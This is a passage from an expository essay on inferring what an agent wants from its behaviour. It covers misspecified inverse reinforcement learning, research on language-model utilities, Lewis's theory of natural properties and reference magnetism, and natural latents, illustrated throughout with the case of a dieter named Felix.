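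Uncertain decisions can also reveal which evidence a doctor overlooks. Suppose a doctor treats patient A, whose probability of a heart attack is 10 percent according to all the tests, but not patient B, whose probability is 60 percent. No probability threshold for treatment fits both decisions. But if the doctor looks only at blood pressure, and on that evidence alone the probabilities are 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B, a threshold of 25 percent explains both. Laidlaw and Russell proved that an observer who knows which evidence the doctor uses can find the threshold as quickly as if the doctor used all of it. An observer who doesn't know can sometimes find both the evidence and the threshold, but she needs far more cases, and the kinds of evidence the doctor might be using must meet a technical condition.

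The method assumes that the doctor would rather be right than wrong, which excludes doctors like Paul. It also assumes that the observer knows the probabilities the doctor acts on. Suppose a doctor thinks heart attacks are twice as likely as they are, and starts treating patients at a real probability of 10 percent because she believes it is 20 percent. The observer will infer that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad. This is the same problem as telling Ruth from Tom. Laidlaw and Russell proved their results mathematically but didn't test them on real decisions, and they note that people may not maximize expected utility.

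### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No observer will have a perfect account of how someone plans, so it matters whether small errors in that account lead to only small errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that they usually do, but not always.

Hong and colleagues first proved that an almost perfect model of how people choose can lead to very large errors about their preferences. Suppose an observer sees someone set a dial to 0.7 and infers that he likes high settings. She doesn't know that people who like low settings set the dial to within a billionth of 0.7 once in a million times. Her model of these people is right 999,999 times in a million, but a setting that close to 0.7 is hundreds of times more likely to come from someone who likes low settings than from someone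 who likes high ones. Hong and colleagues think that such cases are too contrived to matter much in practice.

Hong and colleagues then proved that, under a further condition, the expected error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the difference between the assumed and the real planner. Roughly, the condition is that a person never becomes less inclined to choose an option when its reward goes up. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. They admit that even some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

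Hong and colleagues simulated agents crossing a grid where 30 percent of moves went in the wrong direction. The agents could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal whose larger reward the observer had to infer. Some agents underestimated the risk of slipping, and others undervalued the future. The error in the inferred reward grew with the bias, without sudden jumps. The researchers also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred pad location was larger when the observer assumed near-perfect play, and it shrank steadily as the researchers brought the observer's assumptions closer to the players' real behavior.

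Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected to several steps in this argument. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also measured the distance between two reward functions by subtracting one from the other. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee is very close to a reward of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but a helper who confused the two would always serve the wrong drink. Rewards of 1 and 0 are far from rewards of 100 and 0, but both lead to the same choice. Skalse and Abate instead used their scale from 0 to 1, on which the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

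With this distance, they found a necessary and sufficient condition for an observer to safely assume noisy rationality. Whatever the agent's real reward function is, the agent must behave exactly as a noisily rational agent would with a reward function close to the real one. Suppose someone eats a little more chocolate than is good for her by her own standards, just as she would if she were noisily rational and liked chocolate slightly more. The observer will slightly overestimate how much she likes chocolate. If Felix is weak-willed, he behaves at night like someone who wants cake, even though he wants to avoid it, so the observer will be badly wrong. An observer can't check this condition from behavior, because she would need to know the real reward function first.

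Earlier, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether the observer can at least find out which policies are best for the agent. If she assumes perfect rationality, she has no guarantee of this when the agent departs from it in any way. If she assumes noisy rationality, she will succeed as long as the agent takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. If she is wrong only about the value of β, she will also rank all policies correctly.

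Other small errors can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an observer who assumes a continuous planner, such as noisy rationality, cannot be sure that a small error in the observed behavior will lead to a small error in the inferred rewards. For example, someone who likes tea slightly more than coffee might choose it 50.5 percent of the time, and an observer who records 49 percent will conclude that this person prefers coffee. This matters little if the person hardly cares. But someone may seem indifferent only because strong preferences cancel out in the current situation, as with Vera's rewards for the harbor and the park, and the same mistake could matter a lot in another situation.

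A slightly wrong discount factor can also lead to large errors, because discounting compounds. After 70 days, a reward keeps about half its value at a daily discount factor of 0.99 and about a quarter at 0.98. Suppose a woman whose discount factor is 0.98 is indifferent between a dinner tonight and a concert in 70 days. The concert must be worth about four dinners to her, but an observer who assumes 0.99 will think it is worth two. If a theater trip is worth three dinners to her, the observer will buy her theater tickets when she would rather go to the concert. Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in the discount factor, the observer can't be sure of getting within 0.5 of the true reward function on their distance measure, and they regard 0.5 as a very large error. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about where the agent's actions lead.

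She may also be wrong about the available options. If the shop had sold out of salad, Felix's choice of cake is no evidence that he prefers it to salad. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found this kind of mistake can be catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate reach a different conclusion from Hong and colleagues mainly because they want a guarantee for every possible reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues look at typical data. In each experiment, Hong and colleagues infer a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Their optimism is reasonable when an observer already knows what kind of thing the person wants and only has to fill in a detail. Narrowing the possible rewards can also remove some of the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's results. For example, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which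 policies are best. But the observer then has to be right that the agent's real rewards are that simple.

### The preferences of language models

Researchers have also begun to infer language models' preferences from their choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether these models only repeat opinions or have values that shape their decisions. They gave models choices in many scenarios and tested whether the stated preferences fit a single utility function. They report that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable.

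Coherence is a real finding because choices don't automatically fit a ranking. Ten options make 45 pairs. If a program chose at random from each pair, the chance that its choices would fit some ranking would be about 1 in 10 million. Mazeika and colleagues also considered whether the models' utilities have the expected-utility property, which means that a 50% chance of each of two outcomes is worth the average of the two. A program could rank every outcome consistently and still lack this property.

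Coherent choices don't show what the model wants without an assumption about its planner, and the natural assumption is that it tends to choose what it values more. A model could be like Paul and always pick what it values less, but few people would take that seriously. A more plausible alternative is that the model has no wants and is predicting what a sensible person would answer. People mostly agree that saving ten lives is better than saving one, so a good enough predictor of human answers would give coherent answers too, and they would become more coherent as its predictions improved. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues report therefore fits both explanations.

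An experimenter also has to decide which features of a question should count. Suppose a model usually picks whichever option is listed first. If the experimenter asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, she is treating the effect of order as a mistake. That is surely sensible, but it is a judgment like Broome's about which differences between outcomes should count.

One test of a language model's stated preferences is whether they match what it does when it acts on its own, for instance when it has to give up one thing for another during a long task. Mazeika and colleagues think the values they describe matter for this reason, and argue that adjusting models' outward behavior may not be enough to steer them as they become more autonomous. A match would be evidence that the stated preferences are more than talk, but it wouldn't separate the model's wants from its errors,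 just as watching Felix at more meals wouldn't separate his.

### How people do it

People constantly infer what others want, and from a very young age they seem to assume that others act efficiently. In 1995, the psychologist György Gergely and his colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a larger circle. They then removed the block. The babies looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise, so the babies apparently expected the circle to take the shortest path to its goal.

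Adults often explain an inefficient path by assuming a belief or preference that would make it efficient. Evans and colleagues showed 40 people Beth's long route to the cafe, told them that the noodle shop was closed, and asked them to explain the route in their own words. One explanation was that she had set out for the noodle shop, found it closed, and settled for the cafe. Explanations like this one, based on a false belief, were more common than explanations about avoiding temptation. The same was true among 31 people who saw Alice's route. Some of them said that she hadn't known about the nearer donut store, or that she liked the other one better.

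The answers changed when people already knew something about the agent's tastes. In another experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested the agent liked the cafe, and learned that the agent knew the town well. Of several explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. People therefore use cases in which they think they know what someone wants to work out how that person goes wrong, roughly as Shah and colleagues' program did with known rewards.

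Observers don't always agree about what an agent prefers. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the three trips on which the agent had gone to the donut store twice and the cafe once. Fifty-four percent thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is close to the program's 0.59. But that is 27 people against 23, a result that could easily occur if people in general were evenly split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 points, while the usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives about 14 for a group of this size. The result is evidence that many people don't simply infer that someone prefers what they choose most often, but not that observers agree about what the agent wants.

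The experiment also can't show which half was right, because the agent was a drawing on a grid and had no preferences except any that Evans and colleagues imagined for it. They checked their program against people's judgments, so a good match shows that the program interprets behavior as people do. They acknowledge that researchers need another standard for evaluating such programs.

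## Do natural properties rule out the rival interpretations?

The researchers chose the assumptions in all these experiments. David Lewis thought a further assumption comes from the world, because some properties are better candidates than others for people to think about and want. He developed this idea in the early 1980s in response to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that seemed to show our words could refer to almost anything.

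### Putnam's argument

Quine's proxy functions change what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Putnam's method can also make false sentences true. Suppose a man believes that Rex is a dog, that all dogs bark, and that Tibby doesn't bark, when in fact Rex is a cat. An interpreter can make all three beliefs true by taking "Rex" to refer to the Moon, "Tibby" to the Eiffel Tower, "dog" to apply only to the Moon, and "barks" only to the Moon and the Pacific Ocean.

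An interpreter can do the same with any consistent theory, however long, if the world contains enough objects. A consistent theory is one that some arrangement of objects would make true, and the interpreter can copy that arrangement using whatever objects there are, no matter what they are like.

Putnam applied this to an ideal scientific theory, one that passes every test anyone could make. He concluded that it makes no sense to think, as most people do, that even such a theory might be false, because our words refer to whatever makes the theory true, and there will always be something that does.

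In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) objected to the assumption that words get their referents only from our intention that our theory should be true. This is reasonable for a single new word. A detective can use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and because his other words already refer to things, he may discover that no such person exists. But if all our words get their referents this way at once, nothing prevents the interpreter from choosing the Moon.

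One reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", because the claim about causes is one more belief to interpret, and the interpreter can reinterpret "cause" to make it true too.

Lewis replied that an interpretation has to obey the constraint, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. Suppose a nightclub admits only people over 18. A 15-year-old can make "I am over 18" true by using "18" to mean 12, but he still can't go in. Similarly, if the causal constraint is correct, "cat" has to refer to things that really cause us to use the word, whatever we mean by "cause".

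Putnam can keep asking how the words in each new answer got their reference, so his opponent can never win the debate. Lewis thought one of those answers might still be correct. According to *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, 2019), Lewis later wrote to a friend that he would settle for a draw.

### Green and grue

Lewis thought the missing constraint concerns the things we refer to, rather than causes. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class is. A teaspoon and Saturn therefore share infinitely many properties, such as belonging to the class that contains only them and your left shoe. Sharing a property like this doesn't make two things alike, but a small minority of properties do make the things that have them alike and help explain what those things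 do. Lewis called these properties natural.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known unnatural property. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after 2100 will be blue. Nobody expects this, although the emeralds we have seen fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green".

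Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language, just as the length of the shortest program does. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But imagine people who grow up with the word "grue" and also the word "bleen", which applies to blue things that someone examines before 2100 and green things that nobody examines before then. To define "green", they would have to say that it means grue if someone examines the thing before 2100 and bleen if not. Lewis answers that green things really are more alike than grue things, whatever words people have.

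An interpreter should therefore assume that people who say "green" mean green. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted words. Lewis thought naturalness was a matter of degree. The most natural properties are the ones that fundamental physics discovers, such as mass and charge, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of these would be. The definitions of cats, pencils and puddles would be very long, but the definition of a random collection of objects would be far longer.

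Lewis thought the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using natural properties and making people's beliefs true. It can use an unnatural property when there is good reason to, so the word "grue" does mean grue. But few interpretations use mostly natural properties, and perhaps none of them makes all our beliefs true, so even an ideal theory could be false.

Reference magnetism also counts against some of the odd interpretations in Quine's and Davidson's examples. The city of Rome has edges where the buildings stop, but nothing marks the edges of the area 100 miles south of it. Lewis makes a similar comparison between his cat Bruce and a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at Bruce's edges, but not at the edges of the chunk. Quine's rabbit is a harder case because, as Lewis admits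 in a footnote, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all.

### Natural desires

Lewis thought it better to begin with people's thoughts and use those to interpret their words. He described a person's mind by assigning a credence and a value to every way the whole world might be, and asked when such an assignment fits her behavior. He proved that an interpreter can turn a sensible assignment into a perverse one that fits her behavior equally well.

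We can construct a rival interpretation by swapping worlds that the person could never tell apart. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want ordinary soup, or soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking at it. Here are two interpretations of her, with made-up numbers.

| | Ordinary soup | Kangaroo soup | Expected value of ordering |
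|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible interpretation | Credence 0.99, value 10 | Credence 0.01, value −50 | 9.4 |
| Perverse interpretation | Credence 0.01, value −50 | Credence 0.99, value 10 | 9.4 |

The two soups look and taste the same whenever anyone checks, so nothing Mary experiences will change the relative odds she gives them. Only her total credence in the two possibilities and their average value affect what she does, and the swap changes neither. Omar's unusual tastes would have shown if he could have chosen the weather, but Mary can never choose between the two soups. Asking her doesn't help, because she may use "ordinary mushroom soup" to mean the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

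Lewis concluded that interpreters must also assume that people's beliefs and desires are reasonable, as he had said of Karl, and that this includes a presumption in favor of natural ones. In one of his examples, we should take people to have "a basic desire for long life" rather than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

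A woman born on a Tuesday has reason to make the same choices under either of these desires, such as wearing a seat belt and seeing a doctor. Her behavior could reveal the difference only if she found out that her birth certificate was wrong.

Lewis says the same about intentions, using an example from Saul Kripke. A schoolgirl who does sums intends to add. A rival interpretation is that she intends to "quadd", which gives the same answers as adding unless one of the numbers is above a certain limit, in which case the answer is always 5. If the limit is higher than any number she will ever use, her answers fit both interpretations. Lewis thinks she needs nothing special in her head to make it true that she intends to add, because adding is more natural and is therefore the default. She could intend to quadd, for instance to annoy a philosopher, but there would have to be some positive sign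 of this.

Lewis thought this default holds because being natural is part of what makes something the object of a desire. He wasn't reporting a psychological finding that people tend to want natural things, or advising interpreters to guess that they do. If he is right, the woman born on a Tuesday wants a long life, and the interpretation with the exception for Mondays is false. So Lewis claims there is a fact about which interpretation is correct, whereas Quine held that there is none.

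### What Felix wants

This default counts against two of the five explanations for why Felix, the dieter, eats salad at the shop and cake at night.

| | What he wants | Is it a natural thing to want? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Salad rather than cake | Yes |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | He has no wants to judge |
| Contented | Whatever he does | No |
| Self-defeating | The opposite of whatever he does | No |
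| Embarrassed | Cake rather than salad | Yes |

Wanting a light lunch and a rich snack at night is ordinary. The contented reading looks strange only when we extend it to everything Felix would ever do. His reward function then gives 1 to salad at the shop, cake from his own fridge, salad in a hotel, filing his tax return late and forgetting his sister's birthday. These have nothing in common except that Felix does them, so the reward function is as gerrymandered as grue. Self-defeating Felix's reward function is just as gerrymandered.

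Unlike the simplicity prior, Lewis's default applies only to wants, so it can exclude these two readings. For the same reason, it doesn't count against the creature of habit, whose list of meals is in his planner rather than in his wants. To reject that reading, an interpreter has to assume that people want things, which Lewis would have regarded as another part of charity.

Greta's question, whether Felix is weak-willed or embarrassed, remains open because both versions of him care about salad and cake and only rank them differently. If weak-willed Felix wants to be healthy, the reverse is a desire for ill health, and illness is no less natural a property than health. Schwarz makes the same point about food. A saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup, and we rule out a desire for the mud because we know what people are like.

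Counting negations might separate the two, but it would also make Paul's longing to get wet more natural than Ruth's wish to stay dry. Lewis mentions that theories of natural properties usually leave out negative ones, such as not being golden. If illness is just the absence of health, it may be slightly less natural. By the same rule, staying dry would be less natural than getting wet, because it is just not getting wet. The default also can't distinguish Ruth from Tom, who dislike the same things to different degrees.

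### What makes a property natural?

Many philosophers find the idea of natural properties suspicious because Lewis never defines it. He suggests that we might say similar things literally have something in common, take resemblance as basic, or leave "natural" undefined. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), described Lewis's position as "anti-nominalism". Lewis answered that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special. He also used natural properties to explain what laws of nature are and what makes two things exact duplicates, so he hadn't invented them just to answer Putnam. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham try to reconstruct accounts like these without natural properties.

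Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, gives another reason to think that everyone needs some idea of this kind. We can invent a word like "grue" for every color. If all these words deserved equal trust, the emeralds we have seen would give us no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than purple, and we could never learn from experience.

But Weatherson doubts that the properties we can reasonably generalize about are the ones that matter in physics. Colors are easy to generalize about, although they play no part in fundamental laws. Being an electron matters in physics, but someone who didn't know that electrons were a natural kind would have no good reason to infer the mass of one from the mass of another. Weatherson argues that Lewis needs the kind of naturalness that makes generalizing reasonable, because charity is about which beliefs and desires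 are reasonable. On this view, calling a desire natural is close to saying that it makes sense for someone to have it, which is a different kind of claim from saying that two lumps of silver are alike.

### Measuring naturalness

Lewis measured how natural a property is by the length of its definition in the language of physics. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, says he has no idea what such a definition of shoes or string would look like. He also shows that the most natural interpretation of a language is roughly the simplest one, if we write the interpretations in a language whose basic words name the perfectly natural properties. Lewis's proposal therefore gives the argument about simplicity the reason it needed to prefer one programming language to another. But reversing both Felix's wants and his planner should add as little to his description in this language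 as in an ordinary one, so the proposal doesn't make it easier to choose between weak-willed and embarrassed Felix.

Williams considers three ways to avoid definitions in terms of physics, and finds problems with each. One is to allow perfectly natural properties in sciences such as biology and geology. Another is to say that some properties are more natural than others without explaining this by the length of their definitions, but then an interpreter has no obvious way to compare whole interpretations. Suppose three interpretations differ about "rock", "tree" and "human". The first might be more natural than the second on two of the words, the second more natural than the third on two, and the third more natural than the first on two, so none of them is the most natural overall.

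The third way is to measure definitions in a human language, such as English. But if French speakers use "vert" for slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", this method will wrongly imply that "vert" means green. It would also work poorly for creatures whose surroundings contain nothing we have words for.

In an earlier paper (2007), Williams argued that magnetism might lead to absurd interpretations, on which ordinary sentences are about mathematical structures because these are so natural. Weatherson replied with an example in which O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, and his friend Daniels hears him and walks to the fridge. It is hard to see why Daniels would do this if O'Leary's remark was about mathematics, so we can reject the mathematical interpretation without mentioning naturalness. This is a good defense of Lewis on language, but it works by making sense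 of what people do, and an interpreter choosing between the weak-willed and embarrassed versions of Felix has already used all the evidence of that kind.

### Whether Lewis believed in magnetism

Schwarz argues that Lewis didn't really accept reference magnetism and defended it only to answer Putnam on Putnam's own terms. In Lewis's usual account of language, sentences get their meaning from conventions. For example, people try to say "it's raining" only when it is, and expect others to do the same. Since these conventions depend on what people believe and intend, natural properties could affect the meanings of words only indirectly, by affecting thoughts.

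Janssen-Lauret and MacBride looked for evidence in Lewis's letters. In 1988 he described his own view as "inegalitarian-descriptivist", which seems to combine natural properties with the idea that words refer to whatever makes our theory true. In 2001 he wrote that thought or language with fairly definite content "requires reference magnetism". Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, replied that all the letters are compatible with an indirect role for natural properties. He thinks there is stronger evidence against his own reading in a footnote to one of Lewis's later papers, which Janssen-Lauret and MacBride don't mention. In it, Lewis says some things are by nature better candidates than others to be "referents or objects of thought".

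The dispute makes little difference to Felix's case, because both sides agree that Lewis applied the idea to beliefs and desires. More importantly, Schwarz doubts whether Lewis needed to. Wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo is even stranger than wanting mud, so an interpreter who knows what people usually want could reject both desires for the same reason.

### Why should our wants follow the world's divisions?

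Lewis's main argument is that we have no idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally good candidates. He was more certain that our words have fairly definite meanings than he was of any philosophical theory, so he concluded that something must favor some candidates over others. Quine would have denied that our words have fairly definite meanings. Schwarz agrees with Lewis that they do, but notes that "fairly definite" leaves room for some indeterminacy.

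Magnetism also implies that people could be wrong about what they mean and have no way of finding out. Schwarz imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If natural properties attract words strongly enough, "poiu" might really mean only a member of the Bush administration, even though nobody who uses the word would agree.

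The same could happen with desires. A collector may want a genuine banknote and refuse a perfect forgery. The two differ only in who printed them, so a desire for any piece of paper of that kind is simpler to describe in the language of physics. Lewis would say that her refusal outweighs the default. But if she never comes across a forgery and never thinks about the matter, the default might assign her the wrong desire. Many ordinary human wants, such as winning at chess or keeping a promise, depend on rules and histories that have no special place in physics.

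Evolution might connect our desires with natural properties, since animals do better if they notice real similarities between foods or predators. But Lewis denied that his default depends on any such fact about how we are built. If it did, it would be an ordinary generalization about people and might have exceptions.

We could also ask whether wanting itself, rather than what Felix wants, is natural. If wants really resemble one another and differ from impulses and habits, as silver differs from tin, there could be a fact about whether his nightly urge for cake is a want or a mistake. Williams asks whether, if biology has its own natural properties, psychology might too, with belief and desire among them. He points out that Lewis might then be unable to explain beliefs and desires in terms of anything more basic. We would also need a way to find out whether the brain separates wants from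 impulses and habits, and one proposal is to define naturalness statistically, using variables called natural latents.

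## Can natural latents separate what an agent wants from how it errs?

Researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself favors some concepts over others, so many different learners, human or artificial, will converge on the same high-level concepts when they learn about it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes such a concept as a fairly short summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction. For example, you can predict what a thermometer on the far wall of a room will read from the air's temperature, without tracking every molecule.

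Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's problem that two models can make the same predictions while having very different internal structures. They think concepts still converge in practice. For example, babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee this convergence. If people's wants met those conditions, two observers who predicted Felix's behavior equally well couldn't have unrelated ideas of what he wants.

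### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity we don't observe directly but use to explain what we do observe. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times, and later tosses it ten more times. Let *X*₁ be the results of the first batch, *X*₂ the results of the second, and Λ (lambda) the kind of coin.

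Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two batches have in common, so that they are independent of each other once we know Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

If we take one toss from each batch without knowing the kind of coin, the probability of two heads is 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. That is higher than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because a head in one batch is evidence that the coin favors heads. If we know that the coin favors heads, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and knowing the result of one toss doesn't change the probability of heads on the other.

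Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either batch alone:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Here both functions would return whichever side came up more often. This rule occasionally gives the wrong answer, so Wentworth and Lorell also define an approximate version of redundancy. They measure the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one batch, using the conditional entropy *H*(Λ | *X*₁) in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. One toss of a coin from the bag leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its kind, and ten tosses leave 0.003 bits on average.

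A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. Many variables satisfy only one. A complete record of the first batch satisfies mediation, since someone who has the record can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. But it fails redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct the record from the second batch. A constant, such as the number 7, trivially satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because it doesn't explain why the batches resemble each other.

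The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. We can measure it from any small region of the gas, and once we know it, regions that aren't too close together are roughly independent. Not everything has a natural latent. Two parts of the world have an exact one only if some quantity we could calculate from either part alone accounts for all the dependence between them. In most interesting cases, the latent is only approximate.

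### When two observers must share a concept

Suppose Iris and Hugo both study the coins from the bag. Iris explains the tosses by the kind of coin, and Hugo explains them by some other variable that she knows nothing about. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Iris can be certain that Hugo's variable determines hers, so that someone who knew the value of his could always calculate the value of hers. They assume that:

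- Iris and Hugo agree on how to divide the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- They give the same probability to every possible combination of results, though they may disagree about everything else in the world.
- Each of their variables satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Iris has the guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Iris can calculate her variable from either batch and gets the same answer both ways. Once we fix the value of Hugo's variable, the two batches are independent, so the answers calculated from them are independent too. Two answers can be independent and always equal only if there is just one possible answer, so the value of Hugo's variable determines the value of hers.

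Redundancy is necessary because a complete record of either batch satisfies mediation, so Hugo could be using either record as his variable. If Iris wants a guarantee that his variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, then each record alone must be enough to determine hers, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The uncertainty about Iris's variable, given Hugo's, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. She starts out thinking every possible bias is equally likely. Seeing all the tosses in one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other, mostly because about 6 percent of coins are too close to fair for one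 batch to reliably predict the winner of the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

If Hugo's variable is also a natural latent, his variable and Iris's determine each other, but their values may be labeled differently. Iris might write 1 for the coins that favor heads and 0 for the others, while Hugo does the opposite. Quine's proxy functions are relabelings of this kind, and "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are equally informative about what is in view. The theorem rules out the possibility that Hugo predicts the tosses as well as Iris using a variable unrelated to hers, but it doesn't determine which of two equally informative concepts he has.

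The theorem also assumes agreement about predictions. People who think that emeralds are grue make different predictions from the rest of us, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and can't show that they are being unreasonable. Lewis wanted natural properties to settle that question too.

### Felix among other eaters

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss preferences in their paper, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. The observations are two large blocks of one person's decisions. The person has to come from a varied population, because a natural latent explains why the two blocks resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's decisions. If everyone ate exactly as Felix does, there would be no such difference to explain.

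Suppose Greta has spent two years recording what each member of a large group eats at the shop and at the fridge. *X*₁ is a person's 730 meals in the first year, and *X*₂ is their meals in the second. Half of the group want salad and half want cake. Temptation makes half of each camp eat cake at night regardless of what they want. Everyone also picks the wrong food by accident at one meal in ten. As a result, a quarter of the group usually eat as Felix does, a quarter usually eat salad at both meals, and half usually eat cake at both.

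The table gives the size of each condition's error for several variables that Greta might use. A natural latent needs an error close to zero in both columns.

| Variable | Dependence between the years that it leaves unexplained (mediation) | Uncertainty about it after seeing one year (redundancy) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 for everything | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Whether the person wants salad or cake | 0.5 bits | 0 |
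| The same, with every reward reversed | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| What the person wants, and whether temptation overrides it | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| A reward of 1 for each thing the person does | 0 | 342 bits |
| The person's usual lunch and usual night meal | 0 | 0 |

The creature of habit's reward function is the same for everyone, with all rewards 0, so it fails mediation. Knowing it doesn't help Greta explain why people who ate cake every night last year are eating it again this year.

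The contented reward function, which records the whole policy, fails redundancy. It gives 1 to whatever a person does at each meal, accidents included, and nobody could predict from the first year which nights of the second would have an accident. Each meal adds 0.47 bits of uncertainty, for a total of 342 bits over 730 meals. But the contented reading passes both tests if its reward function records only the person's usual lunch and usual night meal, since these habits are the natural latent. The natural latent test therefore excludes a reward function that records every detail of someone's behavior but accepts one that records only the regular part. If Felix never had accidents and never faced any other choice, the contented reading would pass unchanged.

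A reward function and its negative carry the same information, because anyone who knows one can write down the other. So either both are natural latents or neither is, whereas a simplicity prior might favor one by the few bits a minus sign takes.

A stable bias shows up in both years, just as a stable want does. If Greta knows only that someone wants salad, a year of cakes at night still gives her reason to expect more cakes, so the want alone leaves half a bit unexplained. If she also knows whether temptation overrides the want, nothing is left unexplained. But one year's meals don't always reveal whether it does, because people who want cake eat it at night whether or not they could have resisted it.

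The natural latent is therefore a person's habits, which combine the effects of wants and biases. Greta can calculate someone's habits if she knows the want and the temptation. She can also find the want from the habits by looking at lunch, but only because we built the example that way. If we describe the same people as embarrassed at the shop, she should look at the night meal instead. That version of the want also satisfies redundancy, and it leaves 0.69 bits unexplained. The smaller figure for lunch isn't evidence that lunch shows what people really want, because the two figures would swap if half the group had salad at both meals and a quarter had cake at both, even with Felix unchanged.

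### Looking for what situations have in common

Greta might do better to divide Felix's decisions by situation. Wants may affect what people do nearly everywhere, while many mistakes happen only in particular circumstances, such as being alone with a fridge. If so, what a person's behavior has in common across two sets of situations would mainly reflect what they want.

Suppose she observes each person in 40 situations. In each one, there is a 20 percent chance that the person has a fixed quirk that makes them choose the food they don't want, and the quirks are independent. *X*₁ is the person's behavior in 20 of the situations and *X*₂ their behavior in the other 20. Once we know what someone wants, knowing their quirks in one half doesn't help us predict their quirks in the other, so the want satisfies mediation. For 99.7 percent of people, quirks affect fewer than ten of the 20 situations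 in a half, so the food they choose more often in that half is the one they want. The want is now very nearly a natural latent, and the quirks are not part of it.

This is the best argument from the definitions that natural latents could separate wants from errors, but it depends on our assumption that wants are general and errors are local. If someone is impatient in every situation, both halves would show it, so the natural latent would include impatience even if it is an error. If Felix really wants cake, but only after dark, that want would look like an error. Paul, who always does the opposite of what he wants, would look like someone with the opposite wants. Greta can use the method to separate the general from the particular in Felix's behavior, but she still has to decide whether the general part is what he wants.

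She could also treat people's opinions as the observations. Suppose she asks many judges whether Felix's night-time cake is a mistake, and lets *X*₁ be the verdicts of one half of them and *X*₂ the verdicts of the other. If the judges nearly all agree, she can find the common verdict from either half, and it accounts for what the two halves share. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any variable that fully explains the agreement between the halves must then determine that common verdict. So if a machine predicted the judges as well as she does and explained their agreement by a variable of its own, that variable would determine the human view of Felix.

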